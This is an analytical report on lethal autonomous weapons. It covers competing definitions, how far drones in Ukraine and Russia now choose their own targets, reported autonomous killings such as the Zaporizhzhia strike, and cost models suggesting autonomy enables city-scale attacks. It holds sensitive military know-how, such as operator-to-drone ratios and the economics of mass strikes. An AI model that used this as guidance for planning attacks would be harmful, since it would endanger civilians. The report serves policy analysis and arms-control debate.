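# Lethal autonomous weapons as superweapons and their effect on strategic stability

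## What autonomous weapons and strategic stability are

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Someone still builds it, describes its targets and decides to switch it on, but nobody approves the particular attack. Navies and armies have owned simple versions for decades, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap sensors and small drones have since made possible weapons that travel in large numbers and look for vehicles or people. In a July 2015 open letter, AI researchers and roboticists called for a ban and compared the weapons' revolutionary potential to that of gunpowder and nuclear arms (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*).

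In this report, a superweapon is a weapon that would let its holder kill on the scale of a city or more, or overturn the military balance. The term is looser than the legal category of weapons of mass destruction. Some analysts apply it to small drones because a drone that finds its own target needs no pilot, so an attacker could in principle launch as many as it can buy. Thousands of small attacks could then add up to a very large one.

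### Selecting and attacking

Under most official definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it performs two "critical functions" on its own: selecting a target and attacking it. The machine need not be sophisticated, so a buried mine that explodes when someone steps on it arguably qualifies. Other autonomous abilities don't count, so the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, would not qualify just because it could land on a carrier and refuel in flight by itself.

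The most detailed official definition is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator ("engage" means "attack"). The weapon still qualifies if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. For example, a drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack five tanks on a certain road, even if its software chooses which of the five to hit. The same drone is autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of that model in the valley.

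That line can blur during a single mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's choice still covers what they hit.

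The directive dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the week the deadline ran out, treated the update as still to come, and the 2023 revision still appears to be the current public text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

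The phrase "critical functions" comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) group the Committee's definition with those of the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch as a "standard view". They note that under this view, missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines are autonomous weapons. The Pentagon avoids classifying landmines this way by excluding mines from its directive.

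Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting text on them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. States accepted this wording only provisionally, pending agreement on everything else. Lundgren and Wood quote wording from 2026, which they describe as agreed, that also requires the system to be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a system still falls under the characterisation if people give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects within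 that class to attack. This is close to the American rule about models of tank.

### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to three familiar kinds of weapon, the wordings give different answers:

| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | GGE wording of 2026 | A dissenting definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, usually exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Unclear | Altmann and Sauer: "automatic" |
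| Loitering munition that seeks any enemy radar | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, if the attack can kill | British doctrine of 2017: not autonomous |
| Drone that homes in alone on a target its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Taddeo and Blanchard: possibly autonomous |

A close-in gun is a warship's last defence against missiles. Its radar finds the incoming missile and aims the gun, and in automatic mode the gun fires without an order, because a crew may have only seconds. The Pentagon classes this as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. It waives the senior review when such a weapon defends a crewed ship against sudden or saturating attacks and fires only at objects. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call the gun automatic, because it repeats pre-programmed actions within tight limits, whereas the weapons that concern them would operate for long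 periods in open and changing surroundings. They concede that there is no sharp line between the two. Although the gun is meant to hit missiles, it also seems to count as lethal under the Geneva wording, because it could kill people indirectly. Lundgren and Wood observe that debris from a destroyed target can fall on inhabited areas.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters. Its users choose the class of target and the machine selects the particular radar, so it is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, or at least arguably so, according to Just Security. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which excludes the Harpy. Lundgren and Wood suspect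 a political motive, since so strict a definition meant the Ministry of Defence could declare that Britain had no such weapons and wanted none. The ministry has since softened the definition. Calling a weapon a loitering munition does not show that it is autonomous, however. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American model, mostly flew it by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

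Definitions may differ on whether a drone that homes in on its target alone is an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, autonomous guidance in the final stretch of flight does not make a weapon autonomous if an operator has selected the target. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, were roughly of this type. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could keep a drone on course after the radio link failed, recognise and rank targets, and set off the charge on impact. But the definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, which Lundgren and Wood quote, uses the words "identify, select or attack". Because it says "or" rather than "and", a drone that carries out only the attack on its own might qualify, provided it can also change its own internal states to pursue a goal, as their definition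 requires.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, draws the boundary differently, arguing that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This bears on the third row of the table, because an operator who taps on a target that a program has already found, ranked and highlighted may have selected it only in a formal sense.

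Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition of autonomous weapons can suit every purpose. They argue that the standard definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. A worse defect of stricter definitions is that they can decide the legal argument in advance. If a weapon must rewrite its own rules in the field to count as autonomous, nobody could test it as the law of war requires, and every autonomous weapon would be illegal by definition. Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which lawyers or engineers add whatever a given purpose needs. The broad definition is the useful one for questions about mass attack and stability, which depend on whether each attack takes up a person's attention, however simple the machine.

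The wording also affects companies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

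A common shorthand classifies these weapons by the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself but a person can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, a person can do neither once the weapon is active. The first two correspond roughly to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy did not use the phrase "human in the loop."

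The directive does insist that the people in charge of a weapon keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over how it uses force. According to a separate note from the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. A person therefore need not approve every shot, although readers often take the directive to promise this.

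The same weapon can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack, which would put the operator in the loop. Switching between the two may require only new orders or a different software setting. To have a real veto, a supervisor on the loop also needs enough time to halt an attack, such as ten seconds rather than half a second.

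### Swarms and salvos

A swarm is a set of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate toward a shared goal. A salvo is many weapons launched at once. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, which Altmann and Sauer quote it as describing as capable of "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". Self-healing means that when some drones drop out, the others rearrange to fill the gaps.

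Drones that can divide targets among themselves after losses can hit more targets than the same number of drones with targets assigned beforehand. Suppose twenty drones attack ten targets, the defence has an even chance of shooting down each drone, and every drone that gets through hits its target. If two drones are assigned to each target beforehand, a target escapes only when both are shot down, which has a one in four chance, so the attack hits 7.5 targets on average. If the surviving drones instead spread themselves across as many targets as possible, the average rises to about 9.1. It falls short of ten because sometimes fewer than ten drones survive. Real drones would coordinate less perfectly, and a defender could reduce the gain by jamming their radio links.

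Swarming and autonomy are separate properties. Drones can coordinate their flight while a person approves each attack, and a lone Harpy is still autonomous.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first (crisis stability) or to race in building arms (arms-race stability). Altmann and Sauer take their definitions of both kinds of stability from a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's technical advisory agency.

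The agency defined crisis stability as the degree to which the features of nuclear forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". A weapon is destabilising if it adds to those incentives, especially if it rewards attacking before leaders have had time to gather reliable information and think through their options. Arms-race stability concerns "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". A deployment is destabilising in this sense if it is likely to provoke a matching deployment from the other side and then a still larger one from the first, even if neither side ever comes close to firing.

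The standard Cold War example is the missile that carries multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can each strike a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50, so striking first is foolish. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker can destroy all 100 enemy silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Both sides can work this out, and each knows that the other can too.

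According to Altmann and Sauer, this created pressure to launch on warning, meaning to fire before the enemy's warheads arrived 10 to 30 minutes later. That pressure made human and technical errors in the early-warning systems far more dangerous. The two kinds of instability also reinforced each other. An arms race had produced the multiple-warhead missile, and fear of a first strike in turn drove states to build other carriers, such as nuclear submarines.

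Altmann and Sauer extend crisis instability beyond nuclear weapons to any pressure that pushes rivals from peace into war or leads them to escalate violence. There is precedent for this in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose signatories committed to eliminating the capability for surprise attack with tanks, artillery and aircraft. The wider definition matters for autonomous weapons because most of them carry conventional explosives.

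### Deterrence and second strike

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by shaping what the attacker expects to happen. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation harmful enough to outweigh the gains from a successful attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. A fleet with good close-in guns deters by denial, since an enemy who expects its missiles to be shot down may decide not to fire them. A nuclear submarine on patrol cannot stop an attack, so it deters purely by punishment.

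Deterrence by punishment works only if the means of retaliation survive. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and states protect it by hiding their weapons, moving them, hardening their shelters or keeping several kinds. When both rivals have it, neither can gain by striking first, and neither has to fire hastily on an uncertain warning. The multiple-warhead missile was dangerous because it threatened the land-based forces that a state would use to retaliate.

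Denial and punishment can also conflict. A good enough missile defence weakens the other side's second strike, even though it looks purely defensive, because a state that struck first could use it to stop the few missiles its victim had left. Altmann and Sauer list missile defence and multiple-warhead missiles among the destabilising developments of the Cold War, and Washington and Moscow eventually agreed to limit both.

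## How far weapons now choose their own targets

In most drone attacks in late 2026, a person still picks the target, even if software flies the last stretch. Some weapons pick their own. The Harpy hunts radars, which are easy to identify and locate from the signals they broadcast. Finding a tank or a person in video is much harder. In the summer of 2026, several reports from Ukraine described drones that had chosen targets from video and killed people, though most of the evidence came from Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

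### The steps of an attack

A drone attack has roughly six steps. The table gives the position in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

| Step | What software in the field can do | What usually still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Match the ground below to stored satellite images | Planning the route |
| Search | Scan video for objects of interest | Deciding where to look, and often flying the drone |
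| Recognise | Label vehicles, guns and people, on average from about 1 km | Checking the label and spotting what the software missed |
| Select | Pick a target from a trained class, in tests and a few reported attacks | The choice itself, in most attacks |
| Approach | Follow a moving target and steer into it | Nothing, after the operator locks on |
| Strike | Set off the charge on impact | Nothing |

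Much of this comes from CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Ukraine's long-range drones usually follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. An onboard computer compares the camera view with stored images, so the drone can find its way where Russia jams satellite navigation. The Lyutyi drone has hit many Russian oil refineries, but in early 2025 operators still flew its final approach mostly by hand. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that recognise military equipment and fly the final approach themselves, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

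Software has taken over the final approach to the target more than any other part of an attack. Most small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. With the VGI-9, a common homing module, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on. The module then steers the drone into the target, which can be moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. If the radio link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

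A homing module only has to follow the part of the image that a person has marked. To select a target, software must also identify what that part shows and determine whether to attack it. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published before the reports of summer 2026, draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers and analysts. The interviewees agreed that each function was available separately, but said that nobody had made the whole sequence work reliably.

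People can still control an attack that uses no infantry. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones. According to CSIS, people operated the machines remotely.

### Why jamming moves decisions on board

An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link to send video to the pilot and another to receive commands. A jammer drowns out both signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, so the pilot loses control just before impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs only nine seconds to cross 250 metres. If the pilot locks it onto the target from a kilometre away, it can fly the rest of the way without a link.

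Homing also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings can block the signal as a drone descends. The video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

But homing protects a drone from jamming only at the end of its flight. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target has nothing to lock on to. The VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, but this works only if the jamming stops before the target. To attack inside a large jammed area, a drone has to find and select a target by itself, which it can do without a control link that the enemy could cut.

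A drone that never transmits is also harder to detect. Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia's new autonomous drones might evade conventional detectors.

Fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem while still letting the pilot choose the target and call off the attack. The drone unspools a thin cable that carries video and commands, for up to 40 kilometres according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.

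The cable limits the drone's range, and every drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons a single operator could attack several targets at once, a significant advantage for an army that is short of soldiers. If jamming were the only problem, both armies could keep their pilots and rely on cables for short-range attacks, but the shortage of soldiers gives them another reason to develop autonomous weapons.

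### How much homing improves the odds

The most quoted figures for homing come from CSIS, which puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. These are best read as informed estimates, because they appear to rest on interviews, some of them with companies that sell the modules, rather than on a trial that compared similar drones and targets with and without homing.

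The gain from homing also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. If a homing module raises the rate to 75%, a pilot who used to hit 10% of the time gets 7.5 times as many hits, but one who used to hit 40% gets fewer than twice as many. Homing therefore helps most where good pilots are scarce. CSIS also found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

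The same report says that units with homing often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the success rates, since a hit takes 1.3 drones on average at 75% and about eight at 12%. A hit does not always destroy the target, because the modules can usually bring a drone to a tank but can't reliably strike its weakest point.

Adoption has been fast. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to Trench Art, a website that covers the war, homing spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

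Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, quotes a defence source as saying that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months of mid-2026, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. Rozouvan does not say whether a person approved each target. If nobody did, the Hornet would be by far the most heavily used weapon that chooses its own targets, but "AI targeting" could also mean homing in on a target an operator had picked.

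### Attacks in which software may have chosen

The first widely reported case was in Libya. In March 2021, the United Nations panel of experts monitoring the country's arms embargo reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones and lethal autonomous weapons the year before, while pursuing the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said these weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, and could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

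The panel established that Kargu-2s had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, but it identified no particular attack in which one had selected its own target, and it attributed no death to one acting alone. Many news reports nevertheless took the panel's account to mean that a robot had hunted down and killed people on its own. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button.

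In Gaza, software helped select targets, but people made the final decision. In April 2024, +972 Magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, which leaves little time to catch a mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called the program a database for cross-checking intelligence. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because an officer approved each attack.

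The earliest claim of autonomous killing in Ukraine concerns a 2024 test, which New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) first made public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous under any of the main official definitions, because people chose only the area.

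The account is based on a statement by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." As a supplier, he has an interest in making such drones sound effective, and without footage or a second witness the claim remains unconfirmed.

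Russia's V2U is another disputed case. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the parts in this small attack drone and said that it could search for and select targets by itself. Choussat calls it semi-autonomous. The parts, which include a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, are evidence that the drone could run software for selecting targets, but not that it picks its own targets in combat.

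The best-documented case is an attack on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing model. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous versions in the area since May. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

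The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but it could have been flying to a point that someone had fixed in advance. The evidence that its software chose a target comes from data on its computer, which Russia had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said the data included terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the gas station to find a target there by itself, such as a propane tank. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones from the attack, but the published article does not picture the wreckage of the drone that made the fatal strike.

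The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. It is less clear whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. If the Russian operator selected the propane tanks at this station, they might count as a "specific target group" under the Pentagon's directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the operator gave only a location and the software looked for anything on its target list, the drone was autonomous.

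The drone also missed, because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. The three people died because of a navigation error, not a decision to attack them.

Ukraine is running similar tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. As of August 2026, no deaths from the tests had been reported.

### Why target recognition is unreliable

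Software that selects targets can miss a real target or attack the wrong thing, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10 enemy tanks and 90 other vehicles, some of them friendly, civilian or wrecked. Its software recognises 80% of the tanks and mistakes 10% of the other vehicles for tanks. It then flags 8 tanks and 9 other vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it flags are not enemy tanks. The developer can set the software to require a closer match before it attacks, but the drone will then miss more tanks.

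These numbers are invented, and reliable real ones are hard to find. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on extensive footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure appears to be the model's own confidence score, not the share of its identifications that are correct. The officer's account deserves more weight because Hipp was describing his own company's product.

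Telling friend from foe can be difficult even when the software recognises the object correctly. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so identifying the model may not show whose tank it is. Both also use decoys such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also lists these disguises among the most pressing problems for target recognition. The two claims can both be true, because software that sees through one disguise may fail when the enemy changes it, and developers then have to retrain the software.

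The software also does worse in conditions that its training pictures did not cover. Snow can change the look of a whole landscape, and fog, rain and darkness hide detail. After Ukraine raided Russian bomber bases in 2025, the Russians repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would no longer match the images stored in a drone. Distant targets are also harder to recognise, because they may cover only a few pixels. Better cameras help, especially thermal ones, but they are expensive to put on a drone that flies once.

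Developers try to find these weaknesses before the enemy does. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry tests its models on pictures of the same tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. It has also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, are more accurate than a single large one.

Commanders can avoid part of the problem by choosing where to release the drones. An order to destroy everything in an area, like the one in the 2024 test, does not require software that can tell friend from foe if only enemy soldiers are there. But the commander has to be right about who is there, and any civilians or surrendering soldiers would have no protection.

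An attacker that does not care whom it hits has an easier task. Choussat argues that its drones need only recognise people and fly at them. In the invented example, the 9 wrong vehicles would count as successes if the aim were to kill whoever was inside. Decoys that look like artillery would not protect people in a street, and the attacker would have no troops of its own there to avoid. The attacker might even accept a high rate of missed targets if the drones were cheap enough.

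This attacker would find it harder to do without good navigation. Choussat notes that drones have been able to map buildings and find people inside them since 2022, but that these models typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Choussat expects a disposable version to cost thousands within a few years, and thinks combining the parts is now more a matter of mission design than engineering. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes navigation systems for Ukrainian drones, is less confident. He told Euromaidan Press that matching terrain to images is one piece, and that 35 other things also need to work well. But a drone can kill without navigating well. The one in Zaporizhzhia killed three people even though it could not get around a building.

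## How autonomy lowers the cost of a mass attack

With piloted drones, an army that wants to hit twice as many targets at once needs about twice as many pilots. If the drones select their own targets, it needs twice as many drones but hardly any more people. This is the main reason some researchers think autonomous weapons could kill on the scale of a city, even if each one kills only a person or two.

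### Russell's scaling argument

The best-known advocate of this view is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has campaigned for a treaty for more than a decade. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) called a weapon scalable if its owner can increase its impact just by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them, and supporting those soldiers takes more or less a whole state. He wrote that a million autonomous weapons "need just a few people to acquire and program them".

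Russell (2022) argued that because nobody has to supervise each weapon, the owner could send them all at once. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that one person or a small group "can launch as many weapons as they can afford". The size of an attack would then depend on money rather than on how many people were trained and willing to carry it out.

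Pilots must be willing as well as trained. A leader who orders 5,000 pilots to attack civilians has to worry that some will refuse and others will warn the victims. With autonomous weapons, the leader needs only a few people who will obey.

The crew of a single bomber can already destroy a city with a nuclear weapon, but only a handful of states can make one. Russell claims that autonomy would give similar power to the owners of a cheap weapon built from ordinary parts. Almost by definition, autonomous weapons do not each need their own operator. Most of the disagreement is about whether they can be both cheap and plentiful, which is a question of fact.

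The popular form of the argument is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell made in 2017 with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In the film, the head of an arms company demonstrates palm-sized drones that recognise faces and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell told Crowder (2017) that the film was meant to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

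The film premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought its sales pitch was real, while the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The attacks reported from Ukraine suggest that the ambassador was too confident. However, those reports describe ordinary military drones that search for types of target, rather than the film's palm-sized drones, which use facial recognition.

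### A simple cost model

A short formula shows which costs autonomy changes:

Total cost = F + (K/p) × (c + w/r)

K is the number of targets the attacker wants to destroy and p is the chance that one weapon destroys one target, so the attack takes K/p weapons on average. Each weapon costs c. An operator costs w for the attack and handles r weapons, so each weapon's share of that cost is w/r. F covers costs that do not grow with the size of the attack, such as developing the software.

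Suppose an attacker wants to destroy 1,000 vehicles with weapons that cost $1,000 each and succeed one time in five. The attack takes 5,000 weapons, which cost $5 million whether or not people fly them. If all the weapons have to strike at the same time, a piloted attack needs 5,000 pilots. If the weapons are autonomous and one supervisor can oversee 500 of them, the attack needs 10 supervisors.

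Autonomy may reduce the cost of an attack by much less than it reduces the number of people needed. If pay and training come to $100 per pilot per flight, 5,000 pilots add $500,000 to the $5 million cost of the weapons. Ten supervisors at the same rate add $1,000, so autonomy cuts the total cost by about 9% and the number of people by 99.8%. The saving would be larger for an attacker that trained pilots for a single attack, because it could not spread the cost of training over many flights. At $2,000 each, the pilots would cost twice as much as the weapons. Even so, recruiting, organising and hiding 5,000 people could be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

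An attacker that can spread its strikes over time needs far fewer pilots. If 100 pilots make 50 flights each and a flight takes 20 minutes, they can send all 5,000 drones in about 17 hours. But the surviving vehicles would have most of that time to move or take cover. Autonomy therefore helps most when an attack has to happen all at once, and less in a long war of attrition, where pilots can fly again the next day.

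The success rate and price of each weapon can affect the total cost of an attack more than pilots' pay does. The table excludes fixed costs and operators' pay, and assumes 500 weapons per supervisor in the autonomous cases.

| Attack on 1,000 vehicles | Chance per weapon | Price per weapon | Weapons | Cost of weapons | People needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 20% | $1,000 | 5,000 | $5 million | 5,000 |
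| Autonomous, equally reliable | 20% | $1,000 | 5,000 | $5 million | 10 |
| Autonomous, half as reliable | 10% | $1,000 | 10,000 | $10 million | 20 |
| Autonomous, better but dearer | 50% | $2,000 | 2,000 | $4 million | 4 |

Software that often misses its targets could thus make an attack more expensive than pilots would, and so could good defences, which lower p.

Development costs less per target in a larger attack. If developing the weapon costs $50 million, that adds $50,000 per target in an attack on 1,000 targets but only $500 in an attack on 100,000. This fits Russell's statement to the Lords committee that autonomy has no particular advantage at small scale, where human pilots will be more effective for the foreseeable future. But the software costs almost nothing to copy, and Russell thinks it will inevitably spread. A group that obtained finished software could avoid much of the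 development cost.

The formula overestimates the attack's effectiveness in at least one way, because it assumes that no weapon is wasted on a target that another has already destroyed. If the attacker instead assigns five weapons to each vehicle beforehand, each vehicle has about a one in three chance of surviving all five, so the attack destroys about 670 vehicles rather than 1,000. To make up the difference, the attacker needs either more weapons or weapons that coordinate as a swarm.

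Autonomous weapons may also fail at the same time. Russell has argued that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which could send three instead of one. If their failures were unrelated, at least one of the three would succeed 99% of the time. But copies of the same program tend to fail for the same reasons, so a fog or a new decoy that defeats one may defeat them all, whereas five thousand human pilots are unlikely to all make the same mistake. An autonomous attack that should destroy 1,000 vehicles on average might destroy several thousand or almost none, and the attacker might not know which to expect.

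### How many weapons one person can supervise

No developer appears to have shown as many as 500 weapons per person. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, relays a report by The Times that at least six European companies have tested systems in which one person controls 18 drones. American contractors have demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100 vehicles, and the Pentagon is working on a concept for up to 500, but the article does not give the number of supervisors for either.

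Chinese sources claim higher numbers. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group says one person can control its swarm of 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). In January 2026, Chinese state television reported on a military university's test and said a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to the Asia Society (2026). DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cautions that "controlling" a swarm usually means supervising its mission, not flying each drone. All these figures come from tests or from developers with a commercial interest, and none shows how many drones one person could control in combat.

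The US military is still developing its own software intended to let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quotes an American statement about the program, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The project began in January 2026 and was unfinished in November.

These ratios also mix two kinds of control. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. An operator marked five spots on a video image of an old British tank and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. One person controlled five drones, but also chose the target and where each drone would strike.

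An Israeli officer described a pace of about 20 seconds per target in Gaza. At that pace, a supervisor would need almost three hours to approve 500 targets, so a simultaneous attack with 500 weapons per person is feasible only if the machines select the targets. A rule that a person must approve each strike would therefore limit the size of a sudden attack as well as protect against mistakes.

Besides supervisors, an attack needs people to make, store, maintain and move the weapons, and that work grows with the number of weapons unless machines take it over too. Russell's 2016 claim that a million autonomous weapons would need "no support personnel" therefore seems too strong. Unlike a pilot, however, many of these workers would not have to agree to a particular attack.

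### Would a drone for every person fit in a hangar?

To illustrate the scale of the danger, Russell's 2022 article describes a million small armed quadcopters packed into a regular shipping container, a scenario he calls speculative. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves about 67 cubic centimetres for each weapon, or a cube about 4 centimetres on a side. That is much smaller than the drones now used in the war in Ukraine.

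*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could speed up technology and industry so much that new weapons would arrive in a few years instead of decades. One of its examples is a swarm of deadly insect-sized drones. According to the paper, one drone for each person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so an attacker might be able to build them "quickly and secretively".

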